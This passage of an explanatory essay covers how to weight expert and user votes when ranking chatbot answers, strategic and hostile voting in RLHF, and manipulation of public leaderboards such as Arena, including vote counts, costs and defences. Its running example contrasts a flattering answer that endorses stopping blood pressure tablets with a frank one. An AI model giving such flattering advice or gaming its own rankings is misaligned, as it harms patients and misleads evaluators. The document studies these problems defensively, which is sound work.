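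Users also have information that experts lack. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge then scored the safety of each answer with and without a profile of the user. The answers scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable person.

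The researchers then added up to five personal facts to the questions so the models could adapt their answers. This didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals had ranked which facts mattered most for safety. The study was exploratory, and nobody formally checked the AI judge's scores against human ones, so the exact size of the drop means little. A drop is still plausible, and the same problem applies to human experts who grade answers without knowing who asked.

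In the blood pressure case, the frank answer urges the writer to call their doctor. Only the writer knows whether they have a doctor, or whether they stopped the tablets because they felt dizzy or couldn't afford them. A doctor who knew these things might prefer a different answer from any of the three. But users don't always understand what their circumstances imply. A patient may know they have kidney disease but not how much more dangerous it makes untreated high blood pressure.

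### People often like the way experts give advice

Users don't have a general dislike of expertise. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 US adults advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt and investing for the long term. They wrote each piece of advice in three styles, keeping the recommendation and the reasons the same. One style was neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant, and one was chatty and based on experience, like an online forum. The third imitated a certified financial planner, with a measured tone, general principles and explicit trade-offs.

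Each participant ranked the three versions of one piece of advice, and 47.4% put the planner's style first, 29.1% the forum's and 23.5% the AI assistant's. Among participants who saw no source labels, a similar 47.8% put the planner's style first. Only 7% of all participants said the displayed source had influenced their ranking. Most said they cared about clear reasoning and readability, and about half mentioned honesty about risks.

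The recommendation never changed, so the experiment can't show that people would choose a planner's unwelcome advice over a forum's welcome advice. The researchers also adapted the expert version by hand from ChatGPT's text, rather than using one written by a financial planner. People liked a manner that anyone can copy, and it would presumably make a bad recommendation more appealing too.

The finding is still useful to a developer whose users reject good advice. The frank answer lost to the flattering one by 51 votes to 49, and some of the 51 may have objected to how it was worded rather than to what it advised. A version that explained its reasons clearly and acknowledged why the writer had felt safe stopping the tablets might win without changing the medical content or how votes are weighted.

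### How to tell the causes apart

Since identical votes can have different causes, a developer has to change something about the question and see whether the votes change too. For the blood pressure answers, the tests might look like this:

| Possible cause | What the developer could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't check the claim | Show a pharmacist's fact-check beside both answers | Votes move to the frank answer |
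| Users judge too early | Ask again after users have measured their blood pressure | Votes move once the readings are in |
| Users enjoy agreement | Ask other people to judge the exchange as a stranger's | The flattering answer does worse with outsiders |
| Users know more about their circumstances | Ask users for their reasons and pass them to a doctor | The doctor's verdict changes |
| Users have different values | Try everything above | Neither the votes nor the verdict moves |

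None of these tests fully separates the causes. Users who read in a fact-check that the capsules are useless also lose the pleasure of being praised for taking them, so their votes may change for two reasons. Outsiders have less pride at stake but also less reason to read carefully. The causes can also occur together in one crowd or even one person.

Different values are the hardest cause to establish, because they are inferred only after tests for every other cause have failed to change users' votes. The votes would also stay the same if a fact-check was confusing or a patient never used the blood pressure monitor they were given.

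## How much weight should an expert's judgement get?

When a question has a right answer that most users can't check, a developer might count the vote of an expert, such as a pharmacist, several times. The right multiple depends on how often the expert and the users are each right. It also changes a lot if people make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when judges choose between two answers, one of them correct. Every judge must have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the judges must be independent, so that knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. The majority's chance of error then shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

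If 101 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, on average between 55 and 56 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. The correct answer needs 51 votes, so it wins about 84% of the time. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, which is much worse than a single judge.

The condition of equal ability matters too. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time and two users who are each right 55% of the time get one vote each. The majority is right only 75% of the time, because the users sometimes outvote the expert when both are wrong. The developer would do better to ask the expert alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes such differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

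### The best weights for independent judges

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how to combine judges of different ability. If the judges are independent, and both answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, the most accurate rule is a weighted majority. A judge who is right with probability p gets the weight

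log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula treats each vote as evidence. An expert who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to vote for an answer when it is correct as when it is wrong, so the expert's vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9. The vote of a user who is right 55% of the time multiplies those odds by 55/45, or about 1.22. If the votes are independent, their factors can be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the developer can add up the votes with a weight of 2.20 for the expert and 0.20 for the user.

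One expert's vote cancels those of about 11 users who all vote the other way. But a majority vote of 11 users would be right only 63% of the time, and it would take about 160 users to match the expert's accuracy.

Now suppose 100 users split 80–20, and a panel of experts unanimously sides with the 20. The majority's lead of 60 votes gives odds of about 169,000 to 1 in favour of its answer. Five experts give odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, against it, and six give 531,441 to 1, so it takes six experts to outweigh the majority. Even then, the experts' answer is only about three times as likely to be right as the majority's, so the developer shouldn't treat the result as settled.

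The expert's relative weight depends heavily on how good the users are:

| Users' accuracy | Opposing users that one 90% expert cancels |
|---|---|
| 52% | 27 |
| 55% | 11 |
| 60% | 5.4 |
| 70% | 2.6 |

A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

These calculations assume that the developer knows everyone's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, studied what happens when the developer has to estimate accuracy from past answers. In that case, no rule is best for every set of accuracies. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives infinite weight to anyone with a perfect record, even if the record covers only three questions. A more cautious weight, the success rate minus one half, works with very little data but can't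 take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy. An expert who gets 18 of 20 test questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy of 70% to 97%. If users are right 55% of the time, that expert's judgement should get as much weight as the judgements of 4 to 18 users.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The 80–20 split in the example doesn't fit the assumption that users judge independently. If 100 users did so and were each right 55% of the time, they would split that unevenly on less than one question in a million, so something must have pushed them in the same direction.

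Secret voting doesn't prevent this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence one another can still share evidence, concepts and circumstances that lead them to the same error. In the blood pressure case, almost everyone who stops the tablets feels fine, so many will draw the same wrong conclusion.

Suppose 60% of questions are straightforward, and each user gets these right 75% of the time. The other 40% are misleading, and each user gets these right only 25% of the time. Average accuracy is still 55%, but a large crowd's majority vote is now right only 60% of the time, however many users join, because it gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

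An 80–20 split is equally likely on either kind of question, and straightforward questions are 1.5 times as common. The odds that the users' answer is right are therefore 1.5 to 1 instead of 169,000 to 1. If an expert is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question, one expert outweighs all 100 users, instead of the six required by the earlier calculation.

Shared errors reduce the weight of experts just as much. If six doctors rely on the same outdated guideline and always make the same mistakes, their unanimous verdict counts only as much as one doctor's, with odds of 9 to 1. Two independent specialists who are each right 80% of the time provide stronger evidence when they agree, with odds of 16 to 1. A developer who can afford a few more experts should therefore look for people with different training and sources.

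### Estimating reliability without known answers

A developer often has thousands of judgements without knowing which are correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each judge's error rates in this situation. Its example is patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

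The method describes each judge with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each label for each possible true label. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a cautious doctor labels as "dangerous" 95% of dangerous answers but also 30% of safe ones. The doctor's "dangerous" verdict multiplies the odds of danger by only about 3, while a "safe" verdict multiplies the odds of safety by 14.

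The procedure alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the judges' errors.

1. Start with a guess at the true label of each item, such as the majority's choice.
2. Treat these guesses as true and calculate each judge's confusion matrix, along with how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to update the probability of each label for each item. The probability that the true label is k is proportional to (how common k is) × (the chance that each judge would have given the label they gave if k were true, multiplied over all judges).
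4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of firm guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

A developer can estimate how accurate judges are without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how often the judges agree. Suppose a doctor, a nurse and a user are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and each is equally accurate on good and bad answers. If their errors are independent, the doctor and nurse agree on 74% of items, the doctor and user on 58%, and the nurse and user on 56%. The developer can calculate the original accuracies from these three rates. However, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same rates, so the developer has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

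According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method outperforms majority voting when judges have different patterns of error. The paper also describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each judge an ability and each item a level of easiness, and takes the chance of a correct label to be

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)).

A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. An expert may therefore deserve much less extra weight on the hardest questions than their average score suggests.

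*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption that judges' labels are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. Shared misconceptions violate this assumption, and the method can then rate the wrong people as more accurate. If three users always vote alike because they believe the same myth, and a doctor disagrees with them on 20% of answers, the method estimates that the users are always right and the doctor is right 80% of the time. Adding questions with known answers would expose the mistake.

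### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model relies entirely on questions with known answers. Analysts have used it for forecasts such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level. Experts answer test questions from their own field, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't. The model checks whether experts know how uncertain they should be, as well as how much they know. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the usual procedure:

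1. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the low estimate, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one.
2. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each of the four resulting intervals. With 20 questions, the expected counts for a well-calibrated expert are 1, 9, 9 and 1.
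3. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these counts by at least as much through bad luck.
4. An information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ones.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions.

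The calibration score falls steeply. These are the scores for 20 questions when the misses divide evenly between values that are too low and too high:

| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.006 |

If their ranges are equally informative, an expert with four misses gets about 100 times the weight of an expert with eight.

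This is too harsh when the test questions are related. If several questions concern the same region or year, one surprising event can make an expert miss all of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18–21 questions carried only as much information as 11–13 independent ones. The simplest correction is to treat the 20 questions in the table as 12, which changes the scores for four and eight misses to 0.79 and 0.06. The ratio between the two experts' weights then falls from about 100 to about 13.

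Adding more questions from the same narrow field may not help much. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they provide less information than 16 independent questions, however many there are.

### Does the model beat equal weights?

The case for testing experts is strong, because a professional title doesn't guarantee that someone's stated confidence is justified. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

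It is less certain that the resulting weights improve the panel's answers. In an early comparison of 45 studies, the model scored higher than equal weights in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the model's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Both choices could have raised the model's score relative to equal weights.

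Eggstaff and colleagues made a fairer comparison using data from 62 studies. They set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* treats the results as clear support for the model, though its authors had used the model in their own forecasts.

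A later analysis also favours performance weights, but suggests that an analyst could get much of the benefit by asking experts how sure they are, without deciding which of them to trust. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions. Their baseline was an equally weighted combination of the experts' middle estimates. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, and taking the middle of the result, improved on this baseline by 46%. Doing the same with performance weights improved on it by 65%.

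Short tests remain the main weakness of performance weighting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Panels usually answer a few dozen questions at most, and the resulting weights can look strange. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions about hip fractures, and two surgical residents earned 93% of the weight. The panel's estimates of the risk of death within 30 days ranged from 21% to 63% across the cases with equal weights, and from 12% to 51% with performance weights. The residents may have judged uncertainty better than the others, but 14 questions are weak grounds for leaving the other seven participants with 7% of the weight between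 them.

Tests on AI models avoid this shortage of questions. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, asked panels of language models to give probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions. They used a fifth of the questions to set the weights and tested the panels on the rest. Their weights were much gentler than Cooke's. In effect, each model's weight was proportional to the typical probability it had given to the correct option, so a model that usually gave 90% got less than twice the weight of one that usually gave 50%. These are the accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test:

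| Method | Three similar models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Equal average | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Cooke-style weights | 88.0% | 87.8% |

Weighting helped most when the models differed greatly in ability. In the mixed panel, it was four percentage points more accurate than an equal average, but no more accurate than the best model alone. It made fewer confident mistakes, giving a wrong answer more than 70% probability on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model. For a developer with a few good experts of similar ability, equal weights would probably do almost as well.

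### Judges of unequal skill in reward learning

A developer can account for differences in skill in the reward model instead of counting some votes several times. Each judge gets their own η, which multiplies the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. A higher η means that the judge distinguishes more sharply between answers.

Suppose the frank answer deserves a score 1 point higher than the flattering one. A doctor who picks it 90% of the time has an η of 2.20, and a user who picks it 55% of the time has an η of 0.20. These values equal the optimal voting weights. Early in training, when the scores are equal, the doctor's vote pushes them apart 11 times as hard as the user's. Later, the doctor's vote has a large effect if it contradicts the scores and little effect otherwise.

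A less reliable judge is sometimes more useful than a more reliable one. Near-perfect judges quickly establish which answer is better, but less consistent judges reveal more about how much better it is. This works only if people make more mistakes when the answers are closer in quality.

A single η per judge would also give a doctor's judgement the same weight on jokes as on drug doses. Zheng and Zhang avoided a similar problem by giving each model a separate weight for each subject. In the mixed panel, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point on each of their two tests compared with one overall weight per model.

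A judge can also be consistent without being skilled. A judge who always picks the longer answer will be rated highly reliable when measured against a reward model that has learned to score length. The developer needs some comparisons with known answers to tell consistency from skill.

### AI judges that earn their weight from one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models by how well they follow a written set of values. The models compare one another's answers to everyday questions by standards such as kindness or conservatism, and the method gives more weight to the judgements of models that score well.

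The researchers used the comparisons to estimate how much each judge trusts each model, as shares that add up to 1. A model's final score is the average trust it receives, weighted by each judge's own final score. The calculation starts with equal weights and repeats until the scores settle. Google's original PageRank algorithm ranked web pages similarly, giving more weight to links from important pages.

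This is circular, because the ranking determines who gets to decide the ranking. Consider two flattering models and a frank one, judged on kindness:

| Judge | Trust in flatterer 1 | Trust in flatterer 2 | Trust in frank model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Flatterer 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Frank model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the frank model scores 23%. Its low score then reduces its weight as a judge, which lowers its score to 19% and eventually to 17%. If the panel had two frank models and one flatterer with the same habits, the flatterer would end up with 17%. The developer chooses the panel, and the procedure strengthens whichever view is more common in it.

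Chang and colleagues explicitly assume that a model that behaves more in line with the chosen values is also a better judge of whether others do. This is plausible for some values, but a kind model might be too generous to recognise unkindness, and the calculation can't test the assumption. Changing a model's instructions can also greatly change its weight as a judge. When Chang and colleagues gave five models five different personas, the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%.

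In EigenBench's defence, it is meant for values on which reasonable judges disagree, and it reports a consensus without claiming that it is correct. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) avoids the circularity by having one group estimate the competence of a separate group, but the result then depends on the estimators' own competence.

### Ten experts join the blood pressure vote

Suppose ten doctors join the 100 users in the first crowd, who preferred the flattering answer to the frank one by 51 to 49. All ten rank the frank answer first, the refusal second and the flattering answer last. The table shows how the contests change as each doctor's vote gains weight:

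| Contest | Users only | Doctors at weight 1 | Doctors at weight 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank v. flattering | 49–51 | 59–51 | 159–51 |
| Frank v. refusal | 100–0 | 110–0 | 210–0 |
| Refusal v. flattering | 40–60 | 50–60 | 150–60 |

If each doctor gets one vote, the frank answer becomes the Condorcet winner. It also keeps its lead in the Borda count, so all the rules described earlier now put it first. Any weight above 0.2 would have the same effect, because ten doctors at a weight of 0.2 exactly cancel the users' two-vote lead. If the users are right 55% of the time, the optimal formula would give that weight to an expert who is right only 51% of the time. In a contest this close, whether to ask experts at all matters far more than how much weight they get.

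Experts need more weight when users prefer the other answer by a wider margin. If the users had preferred the flattering answer by 80 to 20, each of the ten doctors would have needed a weight above 6.

A large weight also affects the rest of the ranking. The refusal beats the flattering answer head to head when the weight is above 2, and in the Borda count when it is above 7.1. That order may be right as a judgement about medical risk. But some users may have put the refusal last because they object to a chatbot that won't discuss medication, and a doctor's accuracy on drug questions doesn't justify outvoting them 11 to 1 on that issue.

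### Questions of taste

Every formula here depends on p, the probability that a judge is right. If a question has no right answer, p is undefined and the formulas can't assign a weight. Nitzan and Paroush assume that the judges have identical objectives and differ only in their ability to achieve them. A pharmacist and a patient who both want to know the safe dose fit this assumption, but two users who like different tones don't.

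Software will still produce weights if a developer ignores the distinction. Suppose 60 users always prefer an excited tone and 40 always prefer a neutral one. If Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority's choices, it estimates that the 60 are always right and the 40 always wrong. It then gives the 40 a negative weight, so each of their votes for a neutral tone counts as evidence for an excited one.

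Experts' professional values raise the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts can reflect genuine differences in professional judgement, and that a single stable standard may not exist.

Some questions that look like matters of taste have a right answer for each person. A user can wrongly predict which tone they will still like after a month, and a developer can check by asking again then. Reliability weights make sense for this kind of prediction, but they needn't favour professionals. If the aim were to predict the recipients' ratings in Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy, for example, the formulas would probably give the crowd workers more weight than the experts.

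## How far can a hostile minority move the ranking?

The ten doctors, with one vote each alongside the 100 users, changed the result of the blood pressure vote, giving the frank answer a 59–51 lead over the flattering one. Suppose the company that sells the garlic capsules pays people to join the poll. How many ballots it has to buy depends on the aggregation rule, the margin among honest voters, and how the hired voters vote.

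A strategic voter misreports their preferences to get a result they like better. For example, a user who likes the flattering answer best and the frank one second might rank the frank one last because it is the main rival. A saboteur wants the ranking to serve an interest opposed to the users'. The company wants the flattering answer ranked first and the frank one last. A ballot in that order reports the company's preferences honestly, but it gives a false answer to the developer's question about which reply is better for the patient. So a voting rule that removed every reason to misreport preferences would stop the strategic user but wouldn't change the company's vote.

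Random error is less dangerous than either because it isn't aimed at a particular result. If each of the 110 voters had a 10% chance of clicking the wrong answer, the expected result would be about 58 to 52. The lead would shrink by a fifth, and the errors would reverse a contest this close about one time in eight. Someone who could choose which votes to falsify could reverse it every time by changing only five.

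### Nine ballots or thirty

Nine extra ballots ranking the flattering answer first turn its 59–51 loss into a 60–59 win. It is then the Condorcet winner, so Copeland's rule and the maximal lottery both switch to it.

The Borda count is harder to overturn here. The frank answer has 169 points and the flattering answer 111, a gap of 58. A ballot that ranks flattering, frank, refusal closes the gap by one point, so the company needs 59 of them. A ballot that falsely puts the frank answer last closes it by two points, so 30 are enough.

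The 30-ballot attack needs fewer voters but is easier to spot. None of the 110 genuine voters ranked the refusal above the frank answer, so a block of 30 that did would look odd. The 59-ballot attack copies the most common ranking among real users, so a developer can't detect it from the votes and has to check who cast them.

These numbers depend on the margins, so they don't show that Borda is the safer rule. In the second crowd, whose majorities formed a cycle, the frank answer led the Borda count by 110 points to 105. Three more ballots ranking the flattering answer first and the frank answer last would put the flattering answer ahead. Making the flattering answer the Condorcet winner would take 11 more ballots, because it trailed the refusal by 45 to 55.

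People already in the poll can also change the result by lying. Among the original 100 users, 51 preferred the flattering answer. If 39 of them had moved the frank answer from second place to last, the flattering answer would have won the Borda count by 111 points to 110. With the doctors' ballots included, the frank answer would still have won by 118 to 111 even if all 51 had done this.

Giving experts more weight makes ordinary ballots less useful to an attacker but stolen credentials more useful. If each doctor's vote counts 11 times, the frank answer leads by 159 to 51, and the company needs 109 ordinary ballots to win the majority contest. It could also win, by 161 to 159, with ten impostors who pass as doctors.

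### Why some lies always pay

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a relative of Arrow's theorem, limits what such a rule can look like. It covers any rule that uses ranked ballots, without chance, to pick a single winner. Every such rule has at least one of these features:

1. One voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
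2. No more than two answers can ever win.
3. Some voter, in some situation, can gain by lying.

A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less can only help it win. If the developer asks only about the frank and flattering answers, no user has a reason to lie. Adding the refusal lets users who prefer the flattering answer rank the frank one last, even if they like the refusal less. The developer could limit the vote to two answers, but then whoever picks the two has much of the power.

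The theorem doesn't show that lying often helps a voter. To benefit from lying, a voter usually needs a good idea of how everyone else will vote. A paid crowd worker who sees a few dozen pairs seldom has that information, but anyone can look up the standings on a public leaderboard.

Choosing at random adds only a limited set of strategyproof rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives three examples. One draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two answers at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third flips a coin to choose between these two methods. Gibbard then proves that every strategyproof rule using ranked ballots and chance is a random mixture of rules in which either one voter decides everything or only two fixed answers can win. If there are three or more answers and the rule must also never choose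 an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer, the only option left is to draw a voter at random, perhaps with unequal chances, and adopt that voter's first choice.

A maximal lottery is not of this kind, so users can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. In the second crowd, it gives the frank answer a probability of 1/7, or 14.3%. Fifteen users rank the frank answer first, the flattering answer second and the refusal last. If one of them falsely ranks the refusal above the flattering answer, the refusal's lead over the flattering answer grows from 10 votes to 12. This raises the frank answer's probability to 16.7% and slightly lowers the refusal's.

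One advantage of drawing a ballot is that a hostile group gains only in proportion to its size. With the 110 ballots, the chatbot would give the flattering answer 46.4% of the time. Nine hostile ballots would raise that to 50.4%, whereas under majority rule they would make the chatbot go from never giving the flattering answer to always giving it. But almost half of patients would get bad advice even if nobody attacked the vote, and Gibbard calls his own examples unattractive.

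### One dishonest labeller in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training. In its model, each of k labellers judges answers by giving their own weights to features such as detail and warmth. The developer learns these weights from the labellers' comparisons and looks for the behaviour with the highest average benefit. A strategic labeller answers the comparisons as if their own weights were different.

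One example has only two labellers. The first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 of both features, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total benefit of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. If the first labeller instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, the two weights on warmth cancel and B wins. The first labeller's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

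The damage can be much worse with more labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make one existing method, which tries to maximise average benefit, choose almost arbitrarily bad behaviour. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

Requiring a strategyproof method can also greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a method with k labellers achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 1% with 100 labellers. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one labeller dictate the result or allow at most two behaviours ever to win. The other 99 labellers may want the opposite of what the dictator chooses, and the two behaviours may be nearly worthless to everybody.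 More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even when the developer knows the reported preferences perfectly.

This is a worst case, and labellers who want broadly similar things would lose far less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also gives a more encouraging result for ordinary RLHF. It considers labellers who can misstate which answer they prefer but not how strongly. In the setting it analyses, RLHF comes close to a strategyproof rule when labellers have clear preferences on every question the system will face.

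### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions. It replaces the average of the labellers' weights with the median.

Suppose five labellers give warmth the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean and the median are both 0.4. If the last labeller wants a warmer chatbot and claims a weight of 100, the mean rises to 20.28, while the median stays at 0.4. This labeller can move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.4, which makes the chatbot colder.

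The full method has four steps.

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that would also fit those comparisons reasonably well.
3. Take the median of each feature's weight across labellers, for every combination of values within the ranges.
4. Choose the behaviour whose worst score across all these medians is highest.

The caution in the last step prevents the developer from relying on weights that the data barely supports. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the most a labeller can gain by lying is then proportional to

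κ × √(d / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

The loss of average benefit has two parts. The first comes from using the median instead of the mean and is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of labellers. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights and is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. If a developer doubles the number of labellers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. Most crowd workers judge too few pairs for this.

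The proof also assumes that every labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. The second assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, because explaining the risk of stopping blood pressure tablets limits how cheerful a reply can be.

Even where the assumptions hold, the median has two limits. It treats a true 100 the same as a false one, so it would also ignore a labeller for whom warmth really mattered that much. It also protects against extreme reports but not against large numbers of them. The capsule company could set the median wherever it liked if it had three of the five labellers on its side. When there are only two possible reports, as in a vote between the frank and flattering answers, the median is the majority's choice, and nine hostile ballots still reverse it.

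### Rewarding honest labellers

A developer can reward honesty instead of changing how it combines the votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that encourage truthful answers to subjective questions even when nobody can check them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies repeated rounds of labelling and looks for rules that give workers more influence or pay for honesty than for lying.

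Such schemes suit workers who mainly want the pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and a company that profits from bad medical advice could easily outbid the developer. If influence builds up over time, a saboteur also has a reason to be honest for months and then lie on the one question it cares about.

### Attacks on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards are more exposed to manipulation than paid labelling projects because anyone can vote and a high rank is worth money. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated the cost of an attack on Arena. The researchers worked offline with records of 1.7 million votes and assumed that the attacker could usually recognise the target model's answers.

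Roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the order of leading models. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker also had to request about 206,000 pairs of answers, because the target model rarely appeared in them. An attack was estimated to cost about $440 if there were no defences.

Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. It was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests, and at the time it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. These measures can't stop a determined attacker, who could always hire real people, but they raise the price:

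- **Limits per account** force the attacker to obtain more accounts. With an invented limit of 100 requests each, the 206,000 requests would take 2,060 accounts, and logins make every account more expensive.
- **Rejecting repeated prompts** would add about $2.20 per request by the researchers' estimate. At that price, 206,000 requests cost about $450,000. This would work less well against a model's own developer, who can recognise its answers more easily.
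- **Comparing each user's votes with typical votes** catches crude attackers, but not those who copy the published ranking whenever their own model isn't involved. Adding small random changes to the published scores makes these attackers detectable too, at the cost of a less accurate leaderboard.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added strategic votes to a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. The added votes were on randomly chosen pairs, most of which didn't include the model they wanted to promote. Fewer than 2,000 of these votes, or 2% of the total, moved some models up two or three places, and 10,000 moved one model up 20 places. Votes on other models can help because Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count, so a model rises when its closest rivals lose to anyone. Examining only the votes that involve a suspected model is therefore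 not enough to protect a leaderboard.

The two estimates are similar when measured by the number of pairs an attacker has to see. They look far apart when measured by votes, since a thousand votes is well under 0.1% of 1.7 million. But the earlier attackers skipped every pair without their target, so they needed 45,000 requests to cast the 696 votes that moved the second-placed model to first, and 45,000 is 2.6% of 1.7 million. This is a good argument for stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting on them, one of the defences that Fleisig and colleagues recommend.

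Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of them would be more than 100,000. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the set they tested. These results assume that the attacker can identify the models. For ethical reasons, nobody tried the attack on the live site.

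A hostile minority can also manipulate the ranking without casting false votes. Submitting copies of well-chosen models raised a target by up to 15 places, and so did flooding the site with prompts on which the target does unusually well. Checking voters' honesty stops neither tactic, but a leaderboard can refuse batches of similar models, and it can group prompts by language or topic and give each group a fixed weight.

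### A rule that makes lying less useful

Fleisig and colleagues also tested the harmonic version of the Borda count, in which a first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3, so the lower places matter less. Elections in two Pacific island states provide a rough comparison. Researchers have documented effective strategic voting in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

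Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to Bradley–Terry scores by giving more weight to wins by strong models. With this weighting, the largest gain from submitting copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

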